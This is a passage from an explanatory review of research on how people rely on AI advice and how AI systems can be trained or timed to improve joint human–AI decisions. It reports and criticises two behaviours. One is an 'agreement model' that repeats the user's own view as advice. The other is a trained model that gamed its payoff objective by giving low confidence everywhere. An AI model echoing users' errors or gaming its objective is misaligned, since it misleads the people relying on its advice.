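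The model leaves out the order of the decisions, so it can't represent someone whose trust grows or falls. It also needs some decisions from each person before it can adjust to that person, and this test doesn't show how accurate its predictions would be for someone new.

### Mixtures of different types

Some people respond to advice so differently that an average describes neither group. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that decisions come from several types of decision-maker. Each type forms its own judgement, combines its confidence with the AI's to estimate how likely the advice is to be right, and works out the value of following or rejecting it. That value depends on how bad the type considers a wrong decision to be. The chance of following is then:

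*P(follow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (value of following − value of rejecting)))*

The sensitivity, *s*, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. For the diabetes task, the researchers found two types, with sensitivities of 2.41 and 4.72 and estimated shares of 26% and 74%. If following is worth 0.2 more than rejecting, the first type follows 62% of the time and the second 72%. With no other information about the person, the model weights these by their shares and predicts 69%. In use, it adjusts the weights for each case using similar past decisions, because the same person may behave like different types on different cases.

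The mixture predicted 63.2% of decisions about loans, 77.0% about diabetes and 80.5% about incomes. It beat the threshold rule on all three, by 3 to 14 percentage points. But the best general-purpose method reached 64.6%, 75.4% and 82.6%, so the mixture came first only on diabetes.

The mixture's probabilities were better than those of the other models on loans and incomes, but on incomes its log loss was still 0.656, barely better than the 0.69 from answering 50% every time. A model that was right 80.5% of the time could have scored about 0.49 by stating 80.5% confidence in every prediction. The mixture's probabilities must therefore have been a poor match for how often it was right, although the log loss doesn't show whether it was too sure of some predictions or not sure enough of most. A designer would need to correct the probabilities before using them.

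The mixture infers people's own judgements from the decisions they make with advice, so it doesn't need a separate group working alone. Lu and colleagues compared the inferred judgements with real unaided decisions on loans and diabetes. The inferred judgements were about as accurate as a model trained on unaided decisions, and more accurate when there were few unaided decisions to train on. But the mixture needs the AI to display its confidence, and it doesn't represent learning.

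### Neural networks that include the explanation

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) makes fewer assumptions about how people think. It trains a small neural network to predict a person's final decision from four inputs: the features of the case, the recommendation, the explanation, and each feature multiplied by its weight in the explanation. The last input lets the network learn that people pay more attention to a feature when the explanation emphasises it.

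Each participant made 15 decisions. They saw feature weights from one of two standard methods, or versions with some of the weights randomly hidden or exaggerated. These altered explanations gave the network a wider range of reactions to learn from.

| Task | Participants | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% |

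Li and Yin calculated these accuracy figures with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four. They considered the figures reasonable but did not report a simpler model's accuracy for comparison. If people followed the AI on 75% of the toxic-text cases, for example, predicting that they always would would be almost as accurate as the network. Li and Yin later used the network to alter explanations and changed what people decided, which is better evidence that it learned something about explanations.

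The network has no input for the person's own judgement, self-confidence or previous experience with the AI. It therefore gives the same prediction for everyone who sees the same case, advice and explanation.

### Estimating self-confidence without asking

The threshold rule and confidence-gated reliance both require a measure of the person's self-confidence in each case. Asking for it every time would slow people down, so Mahmood and colleagues used agreement between people as a substitute. They collected 4,644 classifications of 500 images from people working alone, about nine per image. If eight out of nine people chose the same label, they estimated self-confidence on that image at about 0.89. They trained a neural network to predict this estimate for images that nobody had labelled.

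How much people agree can differ from how confident each of them is. If six people out of nine choose "Border Terrier", all nine might be unsure, or six might be certain of one answer and three certain of another. People can also agree on a guess that none of them trusts. Because agreement describes a group, it will underestimate the confidence of a dog breeder who is sure of images that divide everyone else.

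Nine people is also a small sample. Suppose 70% of all possible users would choose the most common label for an image. About a quarter of samples of nine would show agreement of 56% or less, and about a fifth would show 89% or more. With thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, the designer would conclude from the low agreement that people always follow the advice on that image, and from the high agreement that they never do. Training a network on many images averages out some of this noise, but not errors that all the images share.

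A separate mistake is to treat high agreement as a sign that people are right. Mahmood and colleagues point out that people sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the threshold rule may then correctly predict that they will ignore advice they need.

A designer can check the estimates by asking a small sample of intended users how sure they are about the same cases. If professionals will use the AI, they should provide both the labels and the confidence ratings, because cases that confuse online workers may be routine for them.

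### When a behaviour model stops working

A model can accurately predict how often users follow advice on average but still predict individuals poorly. Suppose half of the users always follow the AI and the other half never do. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of following gets the total right but can't predict what any individual will do, even though a single case where the user and the AI disagree would show which group the user is in. Real differences are less extreme. In the nudge experiment, people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were more influenced by immediate recommendations than people who answered intuitively.

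People also change how they use advice as they learn from the AI's successes and errors, and they may check the advice less carefully when tired. The Markov model can represent the learning, but none of these models has an input for fatigue. Sessions of 15 to 30 decisions also provide little evidence of how people behave at the end of a working day.

The hardest problem for behaviour-aware AI is that people may respond differently once the AI changes. Suppose a designer finds that people follow System A on 86% of unsure cases, then replaces A with B. If people followed B at the same rate, team accuracy would be 89.2%. But if confidence-gated reliance is right, B's extra disagreements would reduce the rate to 74% and team accuracy to 87.6%, so the behaviour model fitted to A would be wrong for B.

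How researchers split their data into training and test sets determines which of these failures they can detect. If they split individual decisions at random, as Lu and colleagues did, both sets contain the same people and a mix of early and late decisions. The 2023 test of the Markov model kept all of each person's decisions in the same set, which is the right test for new users. However, each person could take part in that experiment only once, so it can't show whether a model fitted in one month still works in the next.

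A designer should therefore run three tests:

- To test for differences between people, fit the model on some users and predict the decisions of others.
- To test for learning and fatigue, fit it on early sessions and predict later ones, including decisions late in the day.
- To test for the effects of an update, fit it on people using the old AI and predict how a small group will respond to the new one.

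In each test, the designer should group decisions by the predicted chance that a person follows the advice, then check that people in each group followed it about that often. The designer should do this separately for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. A model that assumes people always follow the AI would be right in 69.5% of those trials, but it would predict no recovery from the AI's errors.

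Small gaps between a model's predictions and what people do can be due to chance. Suppose a model predicts that people will follow 80% of the advice in a later month, and they follow 75% of it over 1,000 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, and the gap would be clear evidence of a change. If the decisions came from 50 people making 20 each, with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. The designer would then need data from more people to be sure the model had stopped working.

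## Training the AI for the team's accuracy

Developers usually train an AI to make as few errors as possible on past cases with known answers, counting every case equally. With a behaviour model, they can instead train it so that the team makes as few errors as possible. This matters most when the AI has too little data or too simple a structure to be right on every case. Getting better at some cases can then make it worse at others, and the behaviour model shows which cases matter for the team's accuracy.

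### A user who weighs costs and benefits

Bansal and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained AI systems for a perfectly rational user. The team earns 1 point for a right decision and loses β points for a wrong one. The user can accept the AI's recommendation for free or solve the case alone, which costs λ points of effort and gives the right answer with probability *a*. A user who takes the AI's confidence at face value should accept whenever:

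*AI confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)*

In the main experiments, the user was always right when working alone but lost half a point for the effort, and lost one point for an error. The user therefore accepted recommendations when the AI's confidence was at least 75%.

With these numbers, a less accurate AI can earn the team more points. Suppose one AI is 74% confident in every case and is right 74% of the time. The user never accepts its advice and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per case. Another AI is 95% confident on half of the cases and 51% confident on the rest, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. Its overall accuracy is 73%, but the user accepts its advice on the first half, earning 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points per case, and solves the rest without it, earning 0.5 points per case. The user therefore averages 0.7 points per case.

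The researchers tried to train models for this payoff using data on loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. This was difficult partly because the user ignores all advice below 75% confidence, so small changes to the AI on those cases don't change the payoff, and the training algorithm gets no signal about which changes would help. The researchers got around this by starting from a model already trained for accuracy.

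The expected payoff rose on most datasets, though the AI's own accuracy usually fell. But when the researchers counted right and wrong decisions instead, the payoff fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model they tried. With the simpler model for hospital deaths, the expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the counted payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The two scores differ because a right recommendation adds more to the expected payoff at 99% confidence than at 80%, although the user accepts both. Training could therefore raise the expected payoff without improving any decisions. On one of the loan datasets, the model learned to give low confidence in every case, which left the user to solve them all.

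### Weighting cases by the chance that people follow

Mahmood and colleagues replaced the rational user with the threshold rule, under which people follow the AI only when their self-confidence is no higher than some threshold. This leads to a simple training method:

1. Take a training case on which the person's self-confidence is *C*. If the threshold is below *C*, the person keeps their own judgement, so the team's error is the person's error. Otherwise it is the AI's error.
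2. The threshold varies, so let *F(C)* be the probability that it is below *C*. The expected team error on this case is *F(C)* × *person's error* + (1 − *F(C)*) × *AI's error*.
3. Training the AI doesn't change the person's error, so the first term can be dropped.
4. Adding up the second term over all cases gives the quantity to minimise. It is the AI's ordinary training error, with a weight of 1 − *F(C)* on each case.

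The weight is the chance that the person follows the advice. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, as in the previous section's example, a self-confidence of 0.65 gives a weight of 0.75. If the designer knows the exact threshold, the weight is 1 when self-confidence is at or below it and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the weight is 1 − *C*.

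*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) had already used the same argument for any behaviour model that gives a probability that the person accepts the advice on each case. The argument works only if that probability stays the same while the AI changes.

### Four cases

Suppose a person faces four cases and has a threshold of 0.75. They are confident and right on the first two, and unsure and wrong on the last two. The designer can choose between two AI systems, neither of which is right on all four.

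| Case | Self-confidence | Weight | Person alone | Standard AI | Behaviour-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Accuracy alone | | | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Ordinary training favours the standard AI because it makes one error and the behaviour-aware AI makes two. Weighted training favours the behaviour-aware AI because both of its errors have a weight of zero. Under the threshold rule, the person keeps their own answers on cases 1 and 2 and follows the AI on cases 3 and 4. Team accuracy is 75% with the standard AI and 100% with the behaviour-aware AI.

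The result reverses under confidence-gated reliance, the 2026 rule in which each disagreement on a confident case makes people less likely to follow the AI on unsure ones. The standard AI agrees with the person on both confident cases, so the probability of following it, *r*, is 1 and its team still scores 75%. The behaviour-aware AI contradicts the person on both, so *r* is 0 and the person ignores its right answers on cases 3 and 4. The team scores 50%, no better than the person alone.

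### What happened with real people

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method with 130 online workers, who each classified 18 photographs with help from either a standard or a behaviour-aware AI. The ten possible answers were five everyday objects, such as a golf ball or a parachute, and five dog breeds that most people find hard to tell apart. The researchers used the weight 1 − *C* and estimated self-confidence from how much people in a pilot study agreed with each other.

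| Images | Person alone (pilot) | Standard AI alone | Behaviour-aware AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with behaviour-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The behaviour-aware AI was six percentage points less accurate on its own, but its team was seven points more accurate, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gain came from the dogs, where the method was designed to produce it.

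If a person has to make the final decision, the behaviour-aware AI is the better choice. But the team using it scored 75%, barely above the 73% that the standard AI scored alone. With roughly 1,170 decisions in each group, the margin of error on the team's score is at least 2.5 points, so the two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also stopped training each AI system when it reached about 65% accuracy, close to people's accuracy in the pilot, because a fully trained network would have been so accurate that people could add little. The weights would also have mattered less, because such a network could have learned both the objects and the dogs. The experiment is therefore a better guide to tasks where the best available AI is about as good as people than to tasks where it is far better. In simulations with other stopping points, the team with the behaviour-aware AI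 always did better, though by varying amounts.

On the objects, teams scored 86% with the behaviour-aware AI and 82% with the standard one. The paper's text calls this difference insignificant, but its results table marks it as significant at p < 0.001. The text is probably right, because with about 570 decisions in each group, a four-point difference would give a p-value of roughly 0.06 even if all the decisions were independent. The threshold rule would also struggle to explain a real improvement, because the behaviour-aware AI was itself much worse on objects. The researchers suggest that it helped with some hard photographs of objects.

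Their simulations show how exact the weights need to be. The simulations used 100,000 invented college applicants from two groups, and simulated admissions officers who judged 90% of one group correctly and 60% of the other.

- Weights based on the wrong distribution of thresholds still improved team accuracy in most cases, and 1 − *C* was a good default.
- The gains were largest when the standard AI was strong on the same applicants as the officers. When it was already strong where they were weak, weighting had little to add.
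- Weighting by self-confidence worked better than weighting by the officers' accuracy, especially when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This is because confidence determined when they listened.

All the simulated officers followed the threshold rule, so these results show that the method tolerates wrong numbers in the rule, but not that it works when people don't follow the rule.

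A second experiment with real people supports the general approach. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) asked participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed for people who take advice only when they are uncertain. With its advice, they outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

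McLaughlin and Spiess describe each case by the decisions a manager would make under different recommendations. A manager might hire a candidate if advised to and reject the same candidate if advised not to. If the manager would hire the candidate either way, the recommendation makes no difference. The designer therefore needs to know where advice changes decisions, and self-confidence is only one way to predict that. Another is to randomise some recommendations and see what people do, though this would be hard to justify for real patients or defendants. If the only available data are decisions people made without advice, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from the cases where those people were wrong, assuming that people are more willing to take advice where they decide badly.

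### Supplying what the person lacks

In the cases so far, the person either follows the AI or ignores it. People can also combine its evidence with their own, and then the AI's value depends on whether it has evidence they lack. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. The person and the AI each have some of the clues about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

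Suppose the person and the AI are each right 75% of the time alone, and the person gives the AI's clues the same weight as their own. In this model, team accuracy is 83% if they have no clues in common, 78% if the person already has half of the AI's clues, and 75% if they have the same ones. A developer could therefore improve the team by training the AI on clues the person doesn't have, even if the AI's accuracy stayed at 75%.

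Overlap can also do harm, because people may count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI is right 67% of the time and uses only evidence that the 75%-accurate person already has. A person who treats its advice as new evidence will be right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than without the AI. When the overlap is large, making the AI more capable can increase the harm, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

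Making an AI bigger doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between its clues and the person's. If a larger AI picks up more clues at random from the same pool, the expected share that the person already has stays the same. To reduce the overlap, developers have to train the AI to find the clues people miss.

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap was too small to show clearly whether they counted evidence twice, so the case for training against overlap rests mainly on the theory.

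### Agreeing with people and correcting them

If disagreement reduces trust, an AI has to do two jobs. It has to correct people where they are unsure, and agree with them often enough elsewhere that they listen. Amin and colleagues show how these goals conflict. Under confidence-gated reliance, the team's error rate on unsure cases is:

*AI's error rate + disagreement rate × (person's error rate − AI's error rate)*

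Both error rates are for the unsure cases, while the disagreement rate is for the confident ones. If the person is wrong on 50% of the unsure cases and the AI on 20%, each 10 points of disagreement add 3 points to the team's error rate. If the AI's error rate falls to 10%, each 10 points of disagreement add 4 points, because the team loses more useful corrections when people stop listening to a more accurate AI.

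A more accurate AI usually agrees with people more often, but even an AI that makes no errors contradicts them when they are sure but wrong. To agree with them more often than an error-free AI would, it has to repeat some of their mistakes.

Amin and colleagues also prove that when a single model is trained for both jobs, the corrections lost for each unit of agreement gained can grow without limit as the model approaches the best possible agreement. This happens partly because so little agreement is left to gain. The proof covers simple models and requires the two goals to pull the model in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that one model is not enough, but a flexible enough model could learn to agree on some cases and correct people on others.

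Whether the trade-off matters in practice depends on how much trust people lose. In the 2024 image experiment, the behaviour-aware AI was much less accurate on the images where researchers expected people to be confident, so it must have contradicted them more often there. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, confidence-gated reliance predicts that, on the other images, people would follow the behaviour-aware AI about 15 percentage points less often than the standard AI. Rough estimates from the team scores suggest that they followed it slightly more often, about 78% of the time compared with 71% for the standard AI. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out the predicted fall, but they show no sign of the collapse in the four-case example.

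### A system with two models

Amin and colleagues propose giving each job to a separate model. The agreement model learns to predict the person's decisions, with more weight on cases where people are confident. The correction model learns the right answers, with more weight on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model has the higher confidence.

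For example, the agreement model might predict with 95% confidence that a user will call a photograph a golf ball, while the correction model has only 60% confidence in its answer, so the user sees the agreement model's answer. People's answers vary on a photograph of a terrier, so the agreement model might have only 40% confidence and the correction model 70%. The user then sees the correction model's answer. Users don't have to tell the system how confident they are.

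In the four-case example, this system would agree with the person on cases 1 and 2 and correct them on cases 3 and 4. The person would keep trusting it, and the team would score 100% even under confidence-gated reliance.

The researchers prove that choosing the more confident model is nearly as good as knowing exactly when the user feels sure, if two conditions hold. First, the agreement model must be at least as confident as the correction model on every case where the user feels sure. Second, when the agreement model is chosen on a case where the user feels unsure, its answer must be almost as likely to be right as the correction model's. A designer can check both conditions on a sample of cases with confidence ratings from intended users.

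They tested the system on the photographs of objects and dogs from the 2024 study and again stopped the training early. Without the AI, people were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreement model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correction model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single behaviour-aware model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, choosing by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

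Amin and colleagues report relative gains for the team of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the single behaviour-aware model, or 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points respectively.

This test used the simulated people from the previous section, who follow confidence-gated reliance. The researchers designed both the single behaviour-aware model and the two-model system around that rule, so the test shows only how well both work when users follow it.

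On its own, the two-model system was also almost 13 points more accurate than the standard AI, so some of the team's improvement may have come from that accuracy and not from better handling of trust. To separate the two, the researchers would need to compare the system with a standard AI that was also about 83% accurate. Adding the simulated users lowered the system's accuracy by 7.5 points, so the team did not achieve complementarity. The result is still useful where a person has to make the decision.

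### Advisers trained for one person

The methods above train one AI for everybody. Wolczynski and colleagues instead built TeamRules, which creates a separate adviser for each person. Each adviser gives its advice as short if-then rules, so an expert can read the reason for a recommendation and check it. To build an adviser, the designer needs a record of the person's own decisions, their confidence in those decisions, and when they accepted advice that contradicted them.

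TeamRules chooses its rules to minimise a total over all training cases:

*chance of acceptance × error + α × contradiction*

The first part is the weighting derived earlier. The second is a penalty for each recommendation that contradicts the person, because experts have to spend time working out who is right. If α is 0.3, contradicting someone counts 30% as much as a wrong decision. The algorithm starts with no rules, then repeatedly picks a case that contributes to the total and adds or removes a rule to fix it. It sometimes keeps a change that increases the total, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of rules. TeamRules gives no advice where it expects advice not to help.

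The researchers tested it with simulated people. The table shows the share of wrong loan decisions when contradictions carry no penalty. The standard rules come from a similar method that optimizes only for accuracy, without accounting for the person.

| When the person accepts advice | Person alone | With standard rules | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where they are weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
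| Mostly where they are weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Only where they are strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

People who know exactly when they need help do slightly better with the standard rules. The difference is biggest for people who accept advice only where they are strong. They make no errors there on their own, so advice can only hurt them, and TeamRules learns to give them none. The benefits are modest for the people in the middle row, whom the researchers consider the most realistic. Across five datasets, TeamRules cut their error rate by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points compared with working alone.

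These results also assume that the designer knows exactly when each person will accept advice. In a separate test, the researchers estimated acceptance from limited data. When these estimates were 60–85% accurate, depending on the setting, TeamRules still generally did better than a method that ignored acceptance. Most of the behaviour models in the previous section fall within that range, although many predicted final decisions instead of acceptance.

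People also respond to how confident the AI is. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, extended the method to look for advice that is likely to be right and confident enough to persuade a particular person. They argue that a less accurate adviser can be more valuable if it does well on the decisions that person tends to get wrong. Their evidence again comes from simulations, but the simulated behaviour is based on studies of real people.

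Personal advisers could take a lot of data and work to build. A hospital with 50 radiologists would need enough data on each one to train a separate adviser, and would have to update each adviser as its user learned. Wolczynski and colleagues expect that testing the idea with real experts would require working with each one for a long time.

### Advice that is worse on purpose

Training for the team can mean accepting worse advice on some cases. In the image experiment, the behaviour-aware AI was 63% accurate on everyday objects such as golf balls, compared with 86% for the standard AI. This did little harm because most people can recognise these objects without help. But a new employee, or an experienced one at the end of a long shift, might follow bad advice that the behaviour model predicted they would ignore.

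The method may also harm particular groups of people. In the simulated college admissions, officers were more confident about privileged applicants, so training gave more weight to underprivileged ones. If officers were instead overconfident about underprivileged applicants, the same method would make the AI less accurate for those applicants and leave the officers' mistakes uncorrected.

One defence of weighting is that standard training also affects where an imperfect AI makes errors, for example by favouring common cases over rare ones. A weighted AI is still trained to give the right answer on every case that has any weight.

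An agreement model is harder to defend because it predicts what the user already thinks and presents this as advice. In the first section's example of 100 cases, the person was sure but wrong on six, and a perfect agreement model would endorse all six errors. A doctor who saw the AI agree might take this as independent confirmation and cancel a test that would have revealed the mistake. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI built to agree risks reinforcing people's errors. In their behaviour model, people who feel sure keep their answer whatever the AI recommends, so the model leaves out this risk.

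Bansal and colleagues assume a rational user who accepts confident recommendations without further thought. They also warn that in real settings this behavior could inappropriately shift responsibility to the AI and leave people unprepared for unexpected failures.

A designer can limit these risks by setting a minimum accuracy for every type of case and every affected group, and by telling users where the advice is weak. The system should also not present a prediction of the user's own answer as a recommendation. Telling users where the advice is weak will probably change when they follow it, so the designer would need to collect new data and refit the behaviour model.

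## Choosing when to advise and what support to give

Developers who can't retrain the AI, for example because another company supplies it, can still choose when and in what form users see its recommendations. This avoids one objection to training an AI for the team, which is that developers make its advice worse on purpose. However, users may miss good advice that the system holds back.

### When advice is worth showing

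Suppose a doctor has made a diagnosis and the AI's diagnosis is different. Showing it could correct an error, or it could persuade the doctor to give up a right answer. If one of the two is right, the advice is worth showing when:

*P(AI is right) × chance of switching to right advice > P(doctor is right) × chance of switching to wrong advice*

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, estimated these chances from doctors' diagnoses of synthetic patients. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 60% of its correct diagnoses unless their trust was low. If their trust was high, they also accepted 26% of its wrong ones. The table applies these figures to a doctor who trusts the AI.

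| Out of 100 disagreements | Common conditions | Rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 40 | 25 |
| Doctor is right | 60 | 75 |
| Errors corrected by showing the advice | 24 | 15 |
| Right answers lost by showing it | 15.6 | 19.5 |
| Net change in right answers | +8.4 | −4.5 |

The system should show its advice on the common conditions and withhold it on the rare ones. This doctor accepts 60% of right diagnoses and 26% of wrong ones, so showing advice breaks even when its chance of being right is 0.26 / (0.60 + 0.26), or 30%. Advice can therefore be worth showing even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Doctors with less trust accepted 32% of right diagnoses and 8% of wrong ones, which puts their break-even point at 20%.

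If one kind of error is worse than the other, the designer can multiply each side by the harm the error does. The designer can also add a penalty for reading time to the right-hand side. The harder problem is that people may respond differently once they see only some of the advice.

### Learning when to advise

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a system to choose when to advise people about pretrial release. In the United States, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by estimating the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss their court date. In an earlier experiment, people estimated this risk and then always saw an algorithm's estimate. In 66% of cases, their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

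The new system works in three steps:

1. The person reads about a defendant and estimates the risk, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.
2. A second model, the advising policy, predicts whether the algorithm's estimate is more accurate than the person's, using the case and both estimates.
3. If so, the person sees the algorithm's estimate and can revise their own. Otherwise their first estimate is final.

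The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 estimates by 250 people who had worked without the algorithm. The policy predicts whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate, but not whether the person will accept the advice, so it is simpler than the rule for the doctor.

They then tested it with 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 real defendants with known outcomes. The score is 1 minus the squared error, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the release terms and 0 if not. The middle column shows how often advice was shown when it was more accurate than the person's estimate and hidden when it was not.

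| When people saw advice | Right choice about advising | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm was more accurate | 100% | 0.825 |

People using the learned policy scored about 0.78 on the squared score, significantly but only slightly better than people given constant advice, while the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Answering 30% every time would also have scored about 0.78. People using the learned policy beat the algorithm on a second score, 1 minus the plain error, but that score rewards extreme answers. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so answering 0% every time would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment.

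The last row of the table uses the real outcomes, so it is an upper limit that a designer could not build. The learned policy showed advice in 37.0% of cases, and the algorithm was more accurate than the person in 37.5%. Together with the 74.1%, these figures imply that about a third of the advice the policy showed was no better than the person's own estimate, and that it withheld about a third of the advice that was better.

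The policy also changed the kinds of errors people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people with the learned policy wrongly rated about 102 fewer defendants per 1,000 as high risk than people with constant advice did, but wrongly rated about 31 more as low risk. A court that cared much more about missing high-risk defendants than about wrongly flagging low-risk ones might prefer constant advice.

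People were more likely to follow advice when they saw it less often. With the learned policy, they adopted the algorithm's exact figure 73.5% of the time when it differed from theirs, compared with 30.5% under constant advice. The policy may have picked better moments, which could explain some of the difference. But among people who saw advice at random, those who happened to receive less of it also followed it more often, with a modest correlation of −0.23. A designer who measures switching rates under constant advice may therefore underestimate how readily people will follow selective advice, including when it is wrong.

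### Choosing among kinds of help

Showing or hiding a recommendation are only two of the options. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose among four:

- no help
- a recommendation with an explanation
- an explanation without the recommendation
- a button that reveals the recommendation and explanation

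Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. For example, if the person wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that pilates helps with flexibility, and the participant would still have to work out which set to choose.

Reinforcement learning is a method for learning which action earns the most reward in each situation, or state. Here the state has five parts: whether the participant is high or low in "need for cognition" (how much they enjoy effortful thinking), their score on three initial questions, their record on the concept the question tests, which of four concepts that is, and whether the AI is right. The first three and the last have two levels each, which makes 64 states. The reward for each decision is:

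*reward = (1 − λ) × right now + λ × right later*

"Right now" is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly. "Right later" is 1 if they correctly answer a later question on the same concept without help. Setting λ to 0 trains the system for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning.

The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen help on 24 questions each. From the results, they used Q-learning to fill in a table with an entry for every state and kind of help. For each recorded decision, Q-learning moves the matching entry towards the sum of the reward that followed and a discounted estimate of the best reward available from the next state. When training for accuracy, the researchers ignored future rewards, so each entry estimates how often people in that state answer correctly with that kind of help. The system then gives each person the kind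 of help with the highest entry for their current state.

The table has 256 entries, one for each combination of 64 states and four kinds of help, with an average of about 13 decisions per entry. An accuracy estimated from 13 decisions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so many individual entries must be unreliable. The overall pattern still made sense, because the system trained for accuracy usually gave a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right and often gave no help when the AI was wrong.

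In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people both high and low in need for cognition were more accurate with this system than when they saw a recommendation and explanation every time. A different group in each experiment also reached complementarity with the AI. In the first, people high in need for cognition scored 75% with an AI that was 71.4% accurate. In the second, people low in need for cognition scored 77% with an AI that was 73.3% accurate.

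These results depend on the researchers telling the system whether the AI was right, information no real system would have. A news article from Harvard's engineering school describes this input as the AI's confidence. With real confidence scores, the system would withhold some correct advice and show some wrong advice. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were 59% accurate alone. They would have scored 88% if they had accepted every correct recommendation and decided the other cases with their usual accuracy, but the team fell well short of that even with perfect information about the AI's errors.

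### Adapting to how a person relies on the AI

A questionnaire about thinking style may not show how someone will use a particular AI. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested people directly, using probe questions with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. Participants solved logic puzzles to prescribe medicines for as many fictional aliens as they could in 20 minutes.

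Two probes were enough to correctly place 92% of 147 people in the more or less over-reliant half of the group. Adding response times and personality scores did not help. The 92% may overstate how well probes predict later behaviour, because the researchers defined the two halves by behaviour in the first part of the session, which included the probes. Easy questions worked best as probes, because even careful people may follow the AI on a hard one.

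The researchers used data from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) to choose help for each group. Over-reliant people saw the recommendation immediately when the AI was sure and nothing when it was unsure. The others nearly always saw the recommendation immediately, because they could check a wrong answer. In a second experiment, which adapted the help after two probes, over-reliant people were more accurate with the help designed for them than with the alternatives. The others did about equally well with every kind of help. The AI again counted as unsure exactly when its answer was wrong, so a real system would probably do worse.

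Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the AI's support to how much each person currently trusted it. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI's next recommendation came with an explanation supporting it if trust was below 5, and with reasons it might be wrong if trust was above 8. In one test, 30 people per group answered school science questions with a language model. The results below cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and trust was low or high.

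| | Same help every time | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual. But the help may have changed people's trust, so the two groups' moments of high and low trust may have involved different people and questions. In a separate experiment with doctors and a simulated AI, always showing supporting explanations made final decisions less accurate, while showing them only when trust was low made decisions more accurate.

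A ten-second pause after the recommendation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing the message "the AI is thinking" did not help when trust was low, and the message was false because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

Asking people to rate their trust after every case would be tiresome at work, so the researchers tried five ways of inferring it from events such as the AI's recent successes and failures. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of the five was good at detecting moments of low or high trust.

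A system can also learn what helps each person as they work. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* does this with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different kinds of support and gradually favours those that have worked best in similar cases. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people keep responding to each kind of support in the same way, although their experience with the AI changes their trust. An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues supports this objection. People who had seen a mixture of help came to use the AI differently from those who had always seen the recommendation first.

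### Letting people ask for help
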